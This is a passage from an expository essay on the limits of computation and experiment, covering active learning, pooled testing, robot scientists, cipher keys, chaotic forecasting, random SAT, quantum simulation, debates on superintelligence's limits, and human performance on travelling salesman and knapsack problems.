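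The saving can vanish if the component fails only within a narrow band of temperatures, because most of the tests then go to finding a first failure. Suppose the band covers a thousandth of the range and could lie in any of 1,000 places. In nearly every test the component works, which rules out only one place, so the learner needs about 500 tests for an even chance of finding the band. If the band covers a tenth of the range, random testing takes about ten attempts on average to hit it. The learner can then find each edge by repeated halving, with about ten more tests per edge.

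Dasgupta captured the difference in a number ρ, the splitting index. A query splits the hypotheses well if, whatever the answer, it eliminates at least a fraction ρ of the pairs that still differ by more than the permitted error. Learning takes at least about 1/ρ labels and at most about d/ρ, apart from logarithmic factors, where d measures the complexity of the set of hypotheses. The index is ½ for a threshold but only about ε for the narrowest bands, where active learning saves no labels.

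A new kind of query can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs. In one of Dasgupta's examples, the data lie on a circle and the unknown boundary cuts off a tiny slice, which takes about 1/ε labels to find. He then adds a few points from a second circle, which the same boundary cuts exactly in half. Repeated halving on those points locates the slice and reduces the total to about log(1/ε) labels. But the learner may have to collect a huge number of unlabelled points before it finds the useful ones.

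*The true sample complexity of active learning* argues that such lower bounds need careful reading, because active learning often brings exponential savings in the limit even where researchers believed it did not help. For example, finding a band of fixed width may take 500 tests, but that number does not grow with the precision required at the band's edges. Once the band is found, each halving of the error takes only about one more test per edge.

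### Pooled tests

Blood testing lies between these extremes. In 1943 the economist Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples and testing the mixture, so that one negative result would clear a whole group. Suppose 10 people out of 1,000 have an infection. A laboratory that sorts the samples into 100 pools of ten will find at most ten positive pools. If it then tests everyone in those pools, it needs at most 200 tests instead of 1,000.

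There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten people from 1,000, so the log₂ |H| bound is 78 tests. A method that Frank Hwang published in 1972 repeatedly splits positive pools and needs at most nine more tests than that. But Hwang's method chooses each test based on earlier results. If a test takes a day, Dorfman's plan finishes in two days, while Hwang's could take nearly three months.

Pooling saves tests because infections are rare. When half of the people have the infection, almost every pool is positive, and each person's status carries one full bit of uncertainty. Peter Ungar proved in 1960 that once the infection rate exceeds about 38%, no pooling scheme needs fewer tests on average than testing everyone separately.

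### The work of choosing questions

The log₂ |H| bound covers the number of questions but not the computation needed to choose them. When each question depends on earlier answers, the plan is a decision tree, with a question at every fork and a hypothesis at the end of every branch. In 1976 Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved that finding the tree with the fewest questions on average is NP-hard. *Optimum Binary Search Trees on the Hierarchical Memory Model* (2008) notes that the problem remains NP-hard even if every available test is positive for exactly three hypotheses.

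A greedy questioner always picks the test that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly, without planning ahead. With a million hypotheses and a thousand possible tests, choosing the first question this way takes about a billion look-ups in a table of predictions, and later questions take fewer. The average number of questions stays within a factor proportional to log |H| of the optimum, where |H| is the number of hypotheses, provided no hypothesis is extremely improbable. According to *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (2019), guaranteeing a substantially better factor for all such problems is NP-hard.

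These guarantees are loose. In *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025) allow tests with different prices and prove an approximation factor of 8 ln |H|, which is about 110 for a million hypotheses. *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (2026) gives a method that picks groups of tests and whose worst case is at most 3.65 log₂ |H| times the best possible, or about 73 times for a million hypotheses. Even this smaller factor would allow a 20-question problem to take more than 1,400 questions. But the greedy rule needs only 20 questions when an even split is always available.

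The search can also take exponential time again when there are too many hypotheses to list. Suppose a machine has 300 hidden switches, and each answer reveals that at least one of three named switches is in the position stated for it. Finding a setting that fits all the answers is an instance of 3-SAT. Dasgupta describes his general learning method as "hopelessly intractable" and uses it only to prove how many labels are enough.

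### Learning a hidden machine

For some problems, being able to ask questions also makes the computation easy. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string of symbols, moving between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. In 1978 E. Mark Gold proved that finding the smallest automaton that fits a given list of accepted and rejected strings is NP-hard. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can identify an unknown automaton in polynomial time if it can make two kinds of query. With a membership query, the learner asks whether the automaton accepts a particular string. With an equivalence query, it proposes a complete automaton and, if the proposal is wrong, receives a string that only one of the two automata accepts.

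Angluin's method infers a machine's hidden states from its behaviour. If the machine accepts "ab" followed by "a" but rejects "b" followed by "a", then "ab" and "b" must have left it in different states. The learner keeps a table of beginnings and endings, groups the beginnings that have given the same results so far, and proposes an automaton with one state per group. Every counterexample reveals at least one more state, so the learner needs at most 100 proposals for a machine with 100 states.

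Membership queries alone are not enough. A machine that accepts only one secret string of 40 binary symbols has just 42 states, but finding the string by trial can take about 2^40 attempts, like guessing a password. A counterexample from an equivalence query supplies the string at once. Outside mathematics, investigators usually have nobody to answer equivalence queries. They can test the proposed model on many cases instead, but may miss a rare failure.

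### The robot scientist

Ross King and colleagues tested ways of choosing experiments on real yeast in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004). Their robot had a logical model of how yeast makes three amino acids, but the model did not specify which gene was responsible for each chemical step. Biologists supplied yeast strains that each lacked one gene and could not grow on a basic medium. The robot added nutrients and checked whether the yeast grew, which showed where the missing step might be.

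Testing each of eight genes with nine nutrients, used singly or in pairs, allowed 360 experiments. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* estimates that running them all would have taken more than 180 days. Simulations suggested that five rounds would be enough for most genes, so the researchers limited each trial to five, which took ten days.

The robot estimated what each possible experiment would eventually cost:

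price of the test + p × (remaining cost if the yeast grows) + (1 − p) × (remaining cost if it does not)

Here p is the probability of growth. To estimate the remaining cost, the robot multiplied the average price of the other tests by the uncertainty left in the hypotheses, rounding each log₂ p(h) to a whole number of bits. King, Young and colleagues (2005) explain in *The Robot Scientist Project* that they used this approximation because finding the best series of experiments is NP-hard.

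Choosing experiments this way cost a third as much as always doing the cheapest one, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Random choice was bound to be expensive because a fifth of the possible combinations contained the most expensive nutrient, which cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest. The hundredfold saving therefore doesn't mean a hundred times fewer experiments, and the comparison with the cheapest-first rule is a better test of skill. *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) reports that the robot also needed about as many rounds as the best of nine graduate computer scientists and biologists.

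For five of the eight genes, no choice of experiments could have narrowed the candidate steps to one, because the nutrients needed to separate the last two to four were unavailable. There was also about 25% noise in judging whether yeast had grown. If a quarter of yes-or-no answers are wrong at random, a question with two equally likely answers yields only about 0.19 bits instead of 1. Resolving 20 bits of uncertainty then takes at least about 106 answers on average. Noise at a fixed rate multiplies the number of experiments by a constant, but does not make it grow exponentially with the bits of uncertainty.

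A larger successor investigated 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes whose genes nobody knew. Craven reports that it made 6,657,024 measurements of yeast growth and confirmed 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. Many of these measurements were repeated readings of the same cultures rather than separate experiments. Choosing experiments well still mattered, because King and colleagues estimated that testing every pair of 500 nutrients on every yeast gene would have taken about 1.5 billion experiments. At the planned thousand a day, that would take about 4,100 years.

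### Measured savings in self-driving laboratories

A self-driving laboratory uses a program to choose experiments and robots to carry them out. Most such programs use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, then chooses an experiment that looks promising or whose result is very uncertain. In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected studies that compared these programs with simpler ways of choosing experiments. The simpler methods needed a median of six times as many experiments to reach the same performance, with a range from 1.3 to 100. The programs' advantage tended to grow with the number of adjustable quantities.

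A sixfold reduction in experiments is useful but far from what halving can achieve. Choosing recipes at random takes about 693 experiments to have an even chance of finding one of the best 0.1%. A sixfold reduction brings that to about 115, whereas ten perfect yes-or-no answers, each halving the candidates, would single out one recipe in a thousand. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, sharper peaks in performance took more experiments to find, much like narrow bands of failure. Most of the published comparisons replayed old data or used computer models instead of running two sets of real experiments.

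The advantage over random choice, measured by the best result found, was usually greatest after 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable quantity, then shrank as random choice caught up. In *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (January 2026), the expected best result after 100 rounds was 1.8 times as high as random sampling's for one AI-guided strategy and twice as high for another.

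Few studies compare such programs with people. In one that Adesiji and colleagues describe, 50 expert chemists and an optimiser tried to raise the yield of a reaction with ten adjustable quantities. The chemists did 15% better over the first five experiments, presumably because of their knowledge of chemistry. By the fifteenth experiment the optimiser was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. When the only thing to adjust was a temperature, people needed 13 or 14 trials and the optimiser needed 10.

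Language models can also bring chemical knowledge to the first experiment. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory. Over six months, the model designed more than 28,000 mixtures for making a protein without living cells. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698. During the project, staff gave the model internet access and the paper that described that record, and they also improved the DNA and cell extract. Nobody ran a matching series with random or human-chosen mixtures, so the 40% reduction does not measure how well GPT-5 chose.

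The project also shows how a small-scale test can mislead. The laboratory screened mixtures in tiny wells, then retested promising ones in larger tubes, where the reactions probably get more oxygen. The mixture with the lowest cost in tubes produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre there but only 0.29 in the wells. Another mixture produced less in the tubes (2.77) but more in the wells (0.78), so anyone relying on the wells alone would have preferred it.

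### When answers take time

In mathematics, a computer can check a candidate solution almost immediately. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biomedical tests are slow and costly and only partly settle the question. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, a system at Chalmers University of Technology generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast and 16 amino acids, but the researchers selected only those on five amino acids for testing.

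Automation can shorten the wait in some fields. A laboratory called PoLARIS completed 120 experiments on light-emitting crystals in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*. But a yeast experiment takes about 24 hours however fast the robot works, so 120 of them in sequence would take four months. If each round of research consists of two days of planning and eight of waiting, a machine that plans instantly shortens the round by only a fifth.

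A superhuman reasoner would gain more by needing fewer rounds, but log₂ |H| limits that gain too. On King's small yeast problem, the best graduates did as well as the robot, and a cleverer questioner would have had little room to improve. The chemists failed to find the best reaction conditions, which suggests there is more room in problems with many interacting quantities. A better reasoner could also learn more from existing data, or ask questions all at once by choosing ones that don't depend on one another's answers. In the number game, asking for each of the 20 binary digits takes as many questions as repeated halving, but a laboratory could run all 20 as parallel experiments in a single day.

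Better instruments can reduce the number of experiments needed below log₂ |H|, because that limit applies only to yes-or-no answers. A measurement that can reliably distinguish 1,000 values yields up to about 10 bits, so two such measurements could in principle identify one hypothesis in a million. King and colleagues planned such a change when they replaced their growth-or-no-growth test with full growth curves and cleaner equipment. Inventing an instrument also takes experiments, so a superhuman reasoner would have little use for this advantage without a laboratory. With a laboratory, it might gain more from designing new measurements than from choosing among existing ones.

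## Problems on which the exponential cost stands

Pruning, learned judgement, decomposition and well-chosen questions all rely on some regularity in the task. For a few tasks, nobody has found a regularity that helps enough to avoid the exponential cost. These tasks include finding the key of a good cipher, forecasting a chaotic system far ahead, satisfying certain random sets of constraints, and exactly simulating many interacting quantum particles.

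### Cipher keys

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret string of bits called a key. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's internet traffic, uses keys of at least 128 bits. An attacker who has an encrypted message and knows part of the original text can test any one key almost instantly by decrypting that part and comparing, but there are at least 2^128 possible keys.

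An attacker can't tell when a guessed key is nearly correct. In AES, every bit of the output depends on every bit of the key, so changing one bit of the key changes about half of the output bits. A key with 127 of its 128 bits correct produces the same kind of gibberish as a random guess. Experience with earlier keys doesn't help either, because the owner picks each key at random.

An attacker who tests a billion billion keys per second can search every 84-bit key within a year. A billion times as much computing power raises that limit to 114 bits, because a billion is about 2^30. At that speed, finding a 128-bit key would still take more than 5,000 years on average. The key's owner can cancel such gains with little extra computation. AES is only about 40% slower with a 256-bit key than with a 128-bit key, but the longer key multiplies the attacker's work by 2^128. Even a quantum search would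 need about 2^128 steps to find it.

Nobody has proved that AES is secure. A computer can check a key quickly, so a practical method for solving every problem in NP would also find keys. A proof that P differs from NP would not show that AES is secure, because it would concern only the hardest instances, while a cipher needs nearly every key to be hard to find. For some problems, theorists have connected the difficulty of random instances to that of the worst ones. *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik 2021) gives the example of finding the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. AES has no such proof, and confidence in it rests on the failure of many attacks. In 2011 three cryptographers published an attack that was only about four times as fast as trying every key, which is equivalent to shortening the key by two bits.

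### The forecast horizon

A chaotic system is one in which small differences grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures the system's present state with an error δ. After a time t, the error in the forecast is about

δ × e^(λt)

where λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the largest error that the user can tolerate. Setting δ × e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

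T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Halving the starting error δ lengthens the horizon T by (ln 2)/λ, the time an error takes to double, however long the horizon was before. If errors double every day and the starting error is a thousandth of the tolerable one, the horizon is 10 days. Halving the starting error extends the horizon to 11 days, and making the starting error a billion times smaller extends it to 40.

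The formula looks like the one for the largest instance that a budget can solve, but here the budget is measurement precision. A faster computer or a better algorithm can remove calculation errors, and a better reasoner can estimate the present state more accurately from the same readings, but none of them can recover details that nobody measured.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of a bumper. Measuring the position ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by only 1.4 bounces, and quantum uncertainty limits how precise the measurement can be.

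### Two weeks of weather

The usual limit for weather forecasts is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though many people credit the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. The limit was extrapolated from an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days. A 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues found that cutting starting errors to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. If forecasts are now useful for about ten days, each halving of the starting error adds a day and a half.

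Lorenz found a stricter limit, which meteorologists call the real butterfly effect. The formula for T assumes that errors of all sizes grow at the same rate, so precise enough measurements could extend the horizon indefinitely. In the atmosphere, small eddies change faster than large weather systems, so small errors grow faster than large ones. Suppose the first halving of the error adds two days to the horizon, the second adds one day, the third half a day, and so on. The total gain then never reaches four days, however precise the measurements become.

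Experiments with machine-learned weather models have reopened the question. Vonich and Hakim tested whether better starting data could keep forecasts from GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network, accurate for longer. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and slightly adjusted the starting data to reduce the error. Ten days into the forecast period, the adjusted forecasts had an average squared error 86% lower than the originals. In a subset of 61 forecasts adjusted to reduce error over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days, and some skill was still detectable at 33 days.

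The adjustments used knowledge of the outcome, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. Vonich and Hakim present the forecasts as evidence that suitable starting data exist, and leave open whether a forecaster could find such data in advance. Some of the adjustments also seem to have compensated for flaws in GraphCast. When the researchers gave the same adjusted data to another network, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Longer forecasts also needed finer adjustments. About 7 significant digits were enough for 14 days, but the 32-day runs needed about 16. This roughly matches the formula for T, in which squaring the precision doubles the horizon.

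Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly, which would make the atmosphere more predictable than meteorologists thought. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the networks' behaviour to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motion, so that the networks learn a smoother system in which errors grow more slowly. To test this, they trained networks on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on coarse data for the slow variables showed no butterfly effect, whereas those trained on the full data showed something much like it. Pangu-Weather's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days in the version with 24-hour time steps but only 2.0 days in the version with one-hour steps, though shorter steps also give a network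 more chances to add errors of its own. If this explanation is right, a long-lasting GraphCast forecast does not show that the real atmosphere is equally predictable.

The same experiments also show that predicting less can improve a forecast. In the simplified atmosphere, the networks with coarse data ignored the small eddies but learned their average effect. The networks with complete data forecast the slow, large-scale variables about seven times worse.

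Hassanzadeh and colleagues also recall an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and copy what followed, which is close to a blind search. Neural networks trained on about 40 years of data now beat the best physics-based models on many measures. There is probably still a limit to how far ahead any one day's weather can be forecast, but estimates of that limit have depended on the method.

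### Random constraints

Random logic problems have very little of the structure that solvers exploit in industrial ones. In random K-SAT, a version of 3-SAT with K variables per clause, a computer picks each clause's variables at random and negates each one with probability 1/2.

The difficulty depends on the number of clauses per variable. Each clause rules out one in 2^K of all assignments, so with n variables and m clauses the average number of solutions is

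2^n × (1 − 1/2^K)^m

For large K, the average number of solutions to a random K-SAT formula falls below 1 at about 2^K × ln 2 clauses per variable. Nearly all random formulas below that threshold have a solution, and nearly all above it have none. For 3-SAT, the threshold is about 4.26 clauses per variable. Gamarnik reports that solvers' running times rise steeply near the threshold and fall on either side of it.

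For small K, some heuristics work well even close to the threshold. For large K, every known fast method stops finding solutions at about (2^K/K) × ln K clauses per variable, well below the threshold. For K = 20, that formula gives about 157,000 clauses per variable, while solutions exist up to about 727,000.

The overlap gap property partly explains why the exponential cost stands on some problems. A problem has this property if any two of its solutions are either very similar or very different. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (Gamarnik, 2025) explains why every stable algorithm, one whose answer changes only a little when the problem changes a little, fails on such problems.

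Suppose a formula has 1,000 variables, and its clauses are replaced one at a time with new random ones until none of the originals remain. Suppose also that any two solutions, whether of the same formula or of different formulas in this series, differ in either fewer than 100 values or more than 400, and that solutions of the first and last formulas always differ in more than 400. Consider a stable algorithm whose answer changes by at most 50 values at each step. To solve both the first and last formulas, it would have to give an answer at some step that differs from its first answer in between 100 and 400 values. No such answer is a solution, so the algorithm must fail on at least one of the formulas. Versions of this argument that compare many solutions at once show that stable algorithms fail at roughly the density where known methods stop finding solutions.

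Not all fast algorithms are stable, however. Li and Schramm (2024), in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, proved that finding the shortest route between two points in a random network has the overlap-gap property too. Two nearly shortest routes share either all of their links or almost none, yet standard textbook methods find the shortest route quickly. The k-XOR problem, in which each clause specifies whether an odd or an even number of its variables must be true, also has the property, but a computer can solve it quickly as a set of simultaneous equations.

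*Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses* (2025) tentatively suggests that the property indicates real difficulty only if the chance that an instance lacks it shrinks extremely fast as instances grow. This condition excludes the shortest-route problem but not k-XOR. According to *Ultrametric OGP* (2026), researchers are still working out what the property implies for algorithms in general. A proof that no polynomial-time method works on these random formulas would also prove that P differs from NP, so Gamarnik considers such a proof out of reach for now. If the recent disproofs of ETH are correct, even random 3-SAT can in principle be solved in slightly less than exponential time.

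### Exact quantum simulation

The simplest quantum particle has two basic states, such as a spin that points up or down. A group of n such particles has 2^n combined basic states. A full description of the group needs a number, called an amplitude, for each combined state, so every added particle doubles the memory needed to store the description.

| Particles | Amplitudes | Memory at 16 bytes each |
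|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 billion | 17 gigabytes |
| 50 | about 10^15 | 18 million gigabytes |
| 300 | about 2 × 10^90 | more bytes than there are atoms in the observable universe |

A computer can save memory by recalculating amplitudes when it needs them, but the running time then grows exponentially instead. Pruning is risky because amplitudes can be positive or negative, and many tiny ones can add up or cancel. Decomposition fails when the particles are entangled, meaning that separate descriptions of the parts cannot add up to a description of the whole.

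Decomposition works when entanglement is weak. For a chain of 100 particles in which each half is only weakly entangled with the other, a tensor network may need about 2 million numbers instead of 10^30. But the memory it needs grows exponentially with the entanglement. After a sudden disturbance, entanglement typically grows in proportion to time, so doubling the memory extends the simulation by only a fixed amount, much as halving the initial error does for a chaotic forecast. Chemists more often use density functional theory, which tracks how densely electrons fill each region of space rather than their joint state. It handles hundreds of atoms and is accurate enough for many molecules, but it can fail badly when electrons strongly influence one another, as in some superconductors.

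A quantum computer would avoid the memory problem, because n two-state units can represent n two-state particles. In 1996 Seth Lloyd showed that such a machine could simulate how a system changes over time in polynomial time, provided each particle interacts directly with only a few others. Large simulations would need error correction, which multiplies the number of units required. Even a quantum computer would probably need exponential time in the worst case to find a system's lowest-energy state, which chemists often want. Still, the doubling of memory per particle limits ordinary computers, not every possible mind. Even for ordinary computers the limit is a conjecture, because nobody has proved that they have no faster method.

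### What an agent needs from such problems

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits what any mind can do. Even a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power would have to obey the laws of physics and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead, so it would have little advantage over people on that task. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. But they accept that many other tasks leave ample room to outperform people, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed.

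*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) finds limits on prediction that don't depend on chaos or exponential cost. Benthall is replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a self-improving machine could gain control of the world. He models prediction as Bayesian updating, in which an agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it as data come in. The agent could make its calculations more accurate until they were exact, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. But it would need data to improve its starting probabilities, and it can get new data only by interacting with the world. Benthall concludes that an agent rewriting its own code would not produce an intelligence explosion.

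Benthall's limits give little indication of how far existing minds are from reaching them. An exact Bayesian update is usually far too slow when there are many hypotheses, so a machine could keep improving its approximations for a long time. It could also buy hardware or run experiments, and Benthall leaves open how hard this would be. He accepts that his argument is not decisive.

A common reply is that an agent can plan around what it cannot predict. In the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's *superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that people cope with weather mostly by preparing for whatever comes. Another says that a sensible adviser would propose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. Similarly, an expert pinball player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can reach it rather than calculating 12 bounces ahead.

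Repeated correction can remove the exponential cost altogether. Suppose errors double every day and an agent wants to keep a system close to a planned course. With a single measurement at the start, the precision it needs grows exponentially with the length of the plan. If it can measure the system every day and push it back, a modest precision is always enough:

| Length of plan | Largest starting error, with one measurement | Largest error per day, with daily correction |
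|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1/1,000 of the tolerable error | 1/2 |
| 20 days | 1/1,000,000 | 1/2 |
| 30 days | 1/1,000,000,000 | 1/2 |

The number of measurements grows only in proportion to the length of the plan, as the computation needed for planning does when subgoals divide a long search. Space probes reach distant planets this way, by making small course corrections during the flight. This works only if the agent can influence the system, and nobody can yet steer a storm. Another LessWrong commenter argues that chaos makes steering easier, because a small push at the right moment has large effects. Others reply that the agent would have to keep intervening, and that people who react quickly could undo its pushes.

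The other hard problems often have substitutes too. A random assignment satisfies all but about a millionth of the clauses in a random formula with K = 20, so an agent that can tolerate a few unsatisfied clauses hardly needs to search. An engineer who wants a better superconductor can make a sample and measure it without calculating its amplitudes, and a spy can steal a key instead of computing it. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do but argues that it could still outsmart humanity. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, lists many limits that bind every reasoner, including chaos and P ≠ NP, but still expects that better use of the computers already on Earth could produce enormous amounts of new knowledge.

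Nobody seems to have measured how often substitutes are available across the tasks that people care about. Substitutes are least likely to exist when an opponent has chosen the problem. Someone who encrypts an archive or picks moves at random can create a task that greater intelligence does not make easier. If the owner of a well-encrypted archive destroys the only key, no approximate key will open it, and there is no key left to steal.

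## How well people do on NP-hard problems

How much a superhuman mind could gain on a task depends on how close people already come to the best possible result. Psychologists have measured this on small instances of two NP-hard problems, the travelling salesman problem and the knapsack problem. Programming contests give some idea of how people do on larger and less familiar problems.

### Tours drawn by eye

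In 1996 James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod gave people drawings of 10 or 20 points and asked for the shortest tour through each. On average, people's tours were better than 99.9% of random tours. This is a weak measure of skill, because 20 points allow about 6 × 10^16 tours, and about 60 trillion of them are better than one at the 99.9th percentile. It is more informative to compare people with three well-known heuristics, whose tours were about ten times as far from the best known ones as people's were.

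In traveling salesman experiments, people's tours are typically about 1% longer than the shortest possible tour for 10 to 20 cities and about 11% longer for 120. MacGregor and Chu's (2011) review, *Human Performance on the Traveling Salesman and Related Problems*, reports that people can outperform simple algorithms on fairly small instances.

People are also quick. In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* (2006), Dry, Lee and colleagues timed people on instances with 10 to 120 cities and found that the average solution time grew in proportion to the number of cities, or nearly so. Scott Graham, Anupam Joshi and Zygmunt Pizlo had found much the same in 2000 with six people and up to 30 cities. A person therefore takes about twice as long to solve 20 cities as 10, while the time bound for Held and Karp's exact method rises about 4,000-fold.

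The two figures are not comparable, because Held and Karp's method guarantees the shortest tour and people only draw a good one. A program that visited the cities from left to right would also take little time per city. Surprisingly, people work fast without making their tours much longer than necessary. *Planning Your Route* describes the gap between human tours and the shortest ones as growing very slowly with the number of cities.

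### Outlines and clusters

MacGregor and Ormerod suggested that people start from the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band would form if someone stretched it around all the points. A shortest tour on a flat map never crosses itself, so it has to visit the points on the hull in their order around the band. If h of the n points lie on the hull, the number of tours that keep this order is

(n − 1)! / (h − 1)!

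With ten points, three of them inside the hull, only 504 of the 181,440 possible tours remain. With 20 points, again with three inside, 5,814 remain. MacGregor and Ormerod therefore predicted that difficulty would depend on the number of points inside the hull rather than the total, and both of their experiments supported this. The question is not settled, because in a study by Douglas Vickers and colleagues, cited in *Planning Your Route*, people did worse when more points lay on the hull.

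*A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) turned the idea into a computer model and compared it with human tours of 10 to 60 points. A rival explanation is that people simply avoid crossing their own lines. Any tour without crossings visits the hull points in order, so the two explanations often predict the same tour. People clearly don't just move to the nearest unvisited point. MacGregor notes that this rule gives longer tours than people's and easily produces crossings, which people rarely draw.

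Graham, Joshi and Pizlo proposed that people plan a tour from coarse to fine. The visual system represents a picture at several levels of detail, so a person can plan a rough route between clusters of points and then fill in the route within each cluster. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025) reports an experiment in which people grouped the points of a drawing into clusters and drew a tour of the same points. In 52% of trials, the tour followed the person's own clusters perfectly.

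This is Simon's method of splitting a problem into nearly independent parts. It would explain the near-linear times if clusters stay about the same size while the map grows. The method misses the shortest tour whenever that tour enters a cluster twice.

Acuña and Parada (2010), in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, suggest that people, like heuristic programs, do well because typical instances have structure they can exploit. Their 28 participants worked on 28 instances of the traveling salesman problem and could try again after learning how long their tour was.

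### Packing a knapsack

The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable selection from a set of items, each with a weight and a value, without exceeding a weight limit. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight instances with 10 or 12 items each. A computer displayed the weights and values and added up the totals. People had two four-minute attempts at each instance and earned more the closer they came to the best value.

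Participants found the best selection of items for the knapsack in 37.4% of attempts. On average, a person submitted an answer after trying 14 selections, out of about 1,381 that filled the knapsack. Fourteen random guesses would have succeeded about 10% of the time. The success rate ranged from under 3% on the hardest instance to 74% on the easiest.

People did much better when scored by the value of the items they chose. On average, their selections were worth 97.4% as much as the best one, compared with 85.3% for a randomly filled knapsack. The average was at least 95.8% on every instance, and it tended to be higher on instances where fewer people found the best selection.

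People usually couldn't tell that they had succeeded. Among those who found the best selection on their first attempt, 31.2% missed it on their second. They were also reluctant to remove items they had chosen early on. But different people explored different selections, and on each of the eight instances at least one person found the best one quickly, so a group that compared its answers and kept the most valuable would have solved them all.

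People who spent longer on an instance came slightly closer to the best value but were no more likely to find the best selection. *Not so smart?* used the same eight instances to test "smart" drugs, which some people take to improve their thinking, and found that the drugs increased effort but lowered its quality.

### Which instances people fail on

Murawski and Bossaerts asked whether measures from computer science could account for people's failures. A greedy program adds items in order of value per kilogram until nothing more fits. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms:

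| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | $12 | $2.00 |
| B | 5 kg | $9 | $1.80 |
| C | 5 kg | $9 | $1.80 |

The greedy program takes A and has no room for anything else, so it ends with $12, while B and C together are worth $18. An algorithm by Sartaj Sahni avoids this mistake by trying every set of k items as a starting point and filling the rest of the knapsack greedily. With k = 1, one starting point is B, which leaves no room for A, so the program adds C and reaches $18. The smallest k that leads to the best selection measures how much search an instance needs beyond the greedy rule. With 12 items, there are 12 starting points for k = 1, 66 for k = 2 and 220 for k = 3.

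People succeeded less often as k rose, as they had in an earlier experiment with 124 people on the same instances. The size of the table that dynamic programming would need did not predict success, presumably because no one can keep such a table in their head. Eight instances are too few to separate the effect of k from that of other obstacles, such as closely correlated values and weights, which make the value-to-weight ratios hard to rank by mental arithmetic. Nor can k be used to predict how hard a new instance will be, because calculating it requires the solution.

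Juan Pablo Franco and colleagues looked for measures of hardness that don't depend on a particular algorithm. They used yes-or-no questions. In *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, for example, people decide whether any selection of items within a weight limit reaches a target value. In 2022 the team reported that their measures predicted accuracy and time spent on versions of the knapsack problem, the travelling salesman problem and 3-SAT. Questions near the boundary between yes and no tend to be hardest, much as random 3-SAT is hardest for programs near its threshold. *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation* reports that recent studies show computational complexity affects people's effort, response times and performance.

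*Uncertainty and computational complexity* points out that there is no formal description of how the brain computes, so whether computational complexity matters to people is an empirical question. The experiments support the claim, made by defenders of the complexity argument, that the limits studied by computer scientists also affect human minds. They give less support to the idea that these limits do much harm, since people who failed to find the best solution to a knapsack problem still obtained nearly all of its value.

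### The most that a perfect solver could add

If a person's tour is longer than the shortest one by a fraction x, a perfect solver can shorten it by

x / (1 + x)

A tour that is 5% longer than the shortest one can be shortened by at most 4.8%. For typical human tours, the most that can be saved is about 1% with 10 or 20 cities and about 10% with 120 cities. A knapsack worth 97.4% of the best possible value can gain at most 2.7%. These limits hold for any mind, however intelligent, and unlike most limits in complexity theory, they don't depend on an unproved conjecture.

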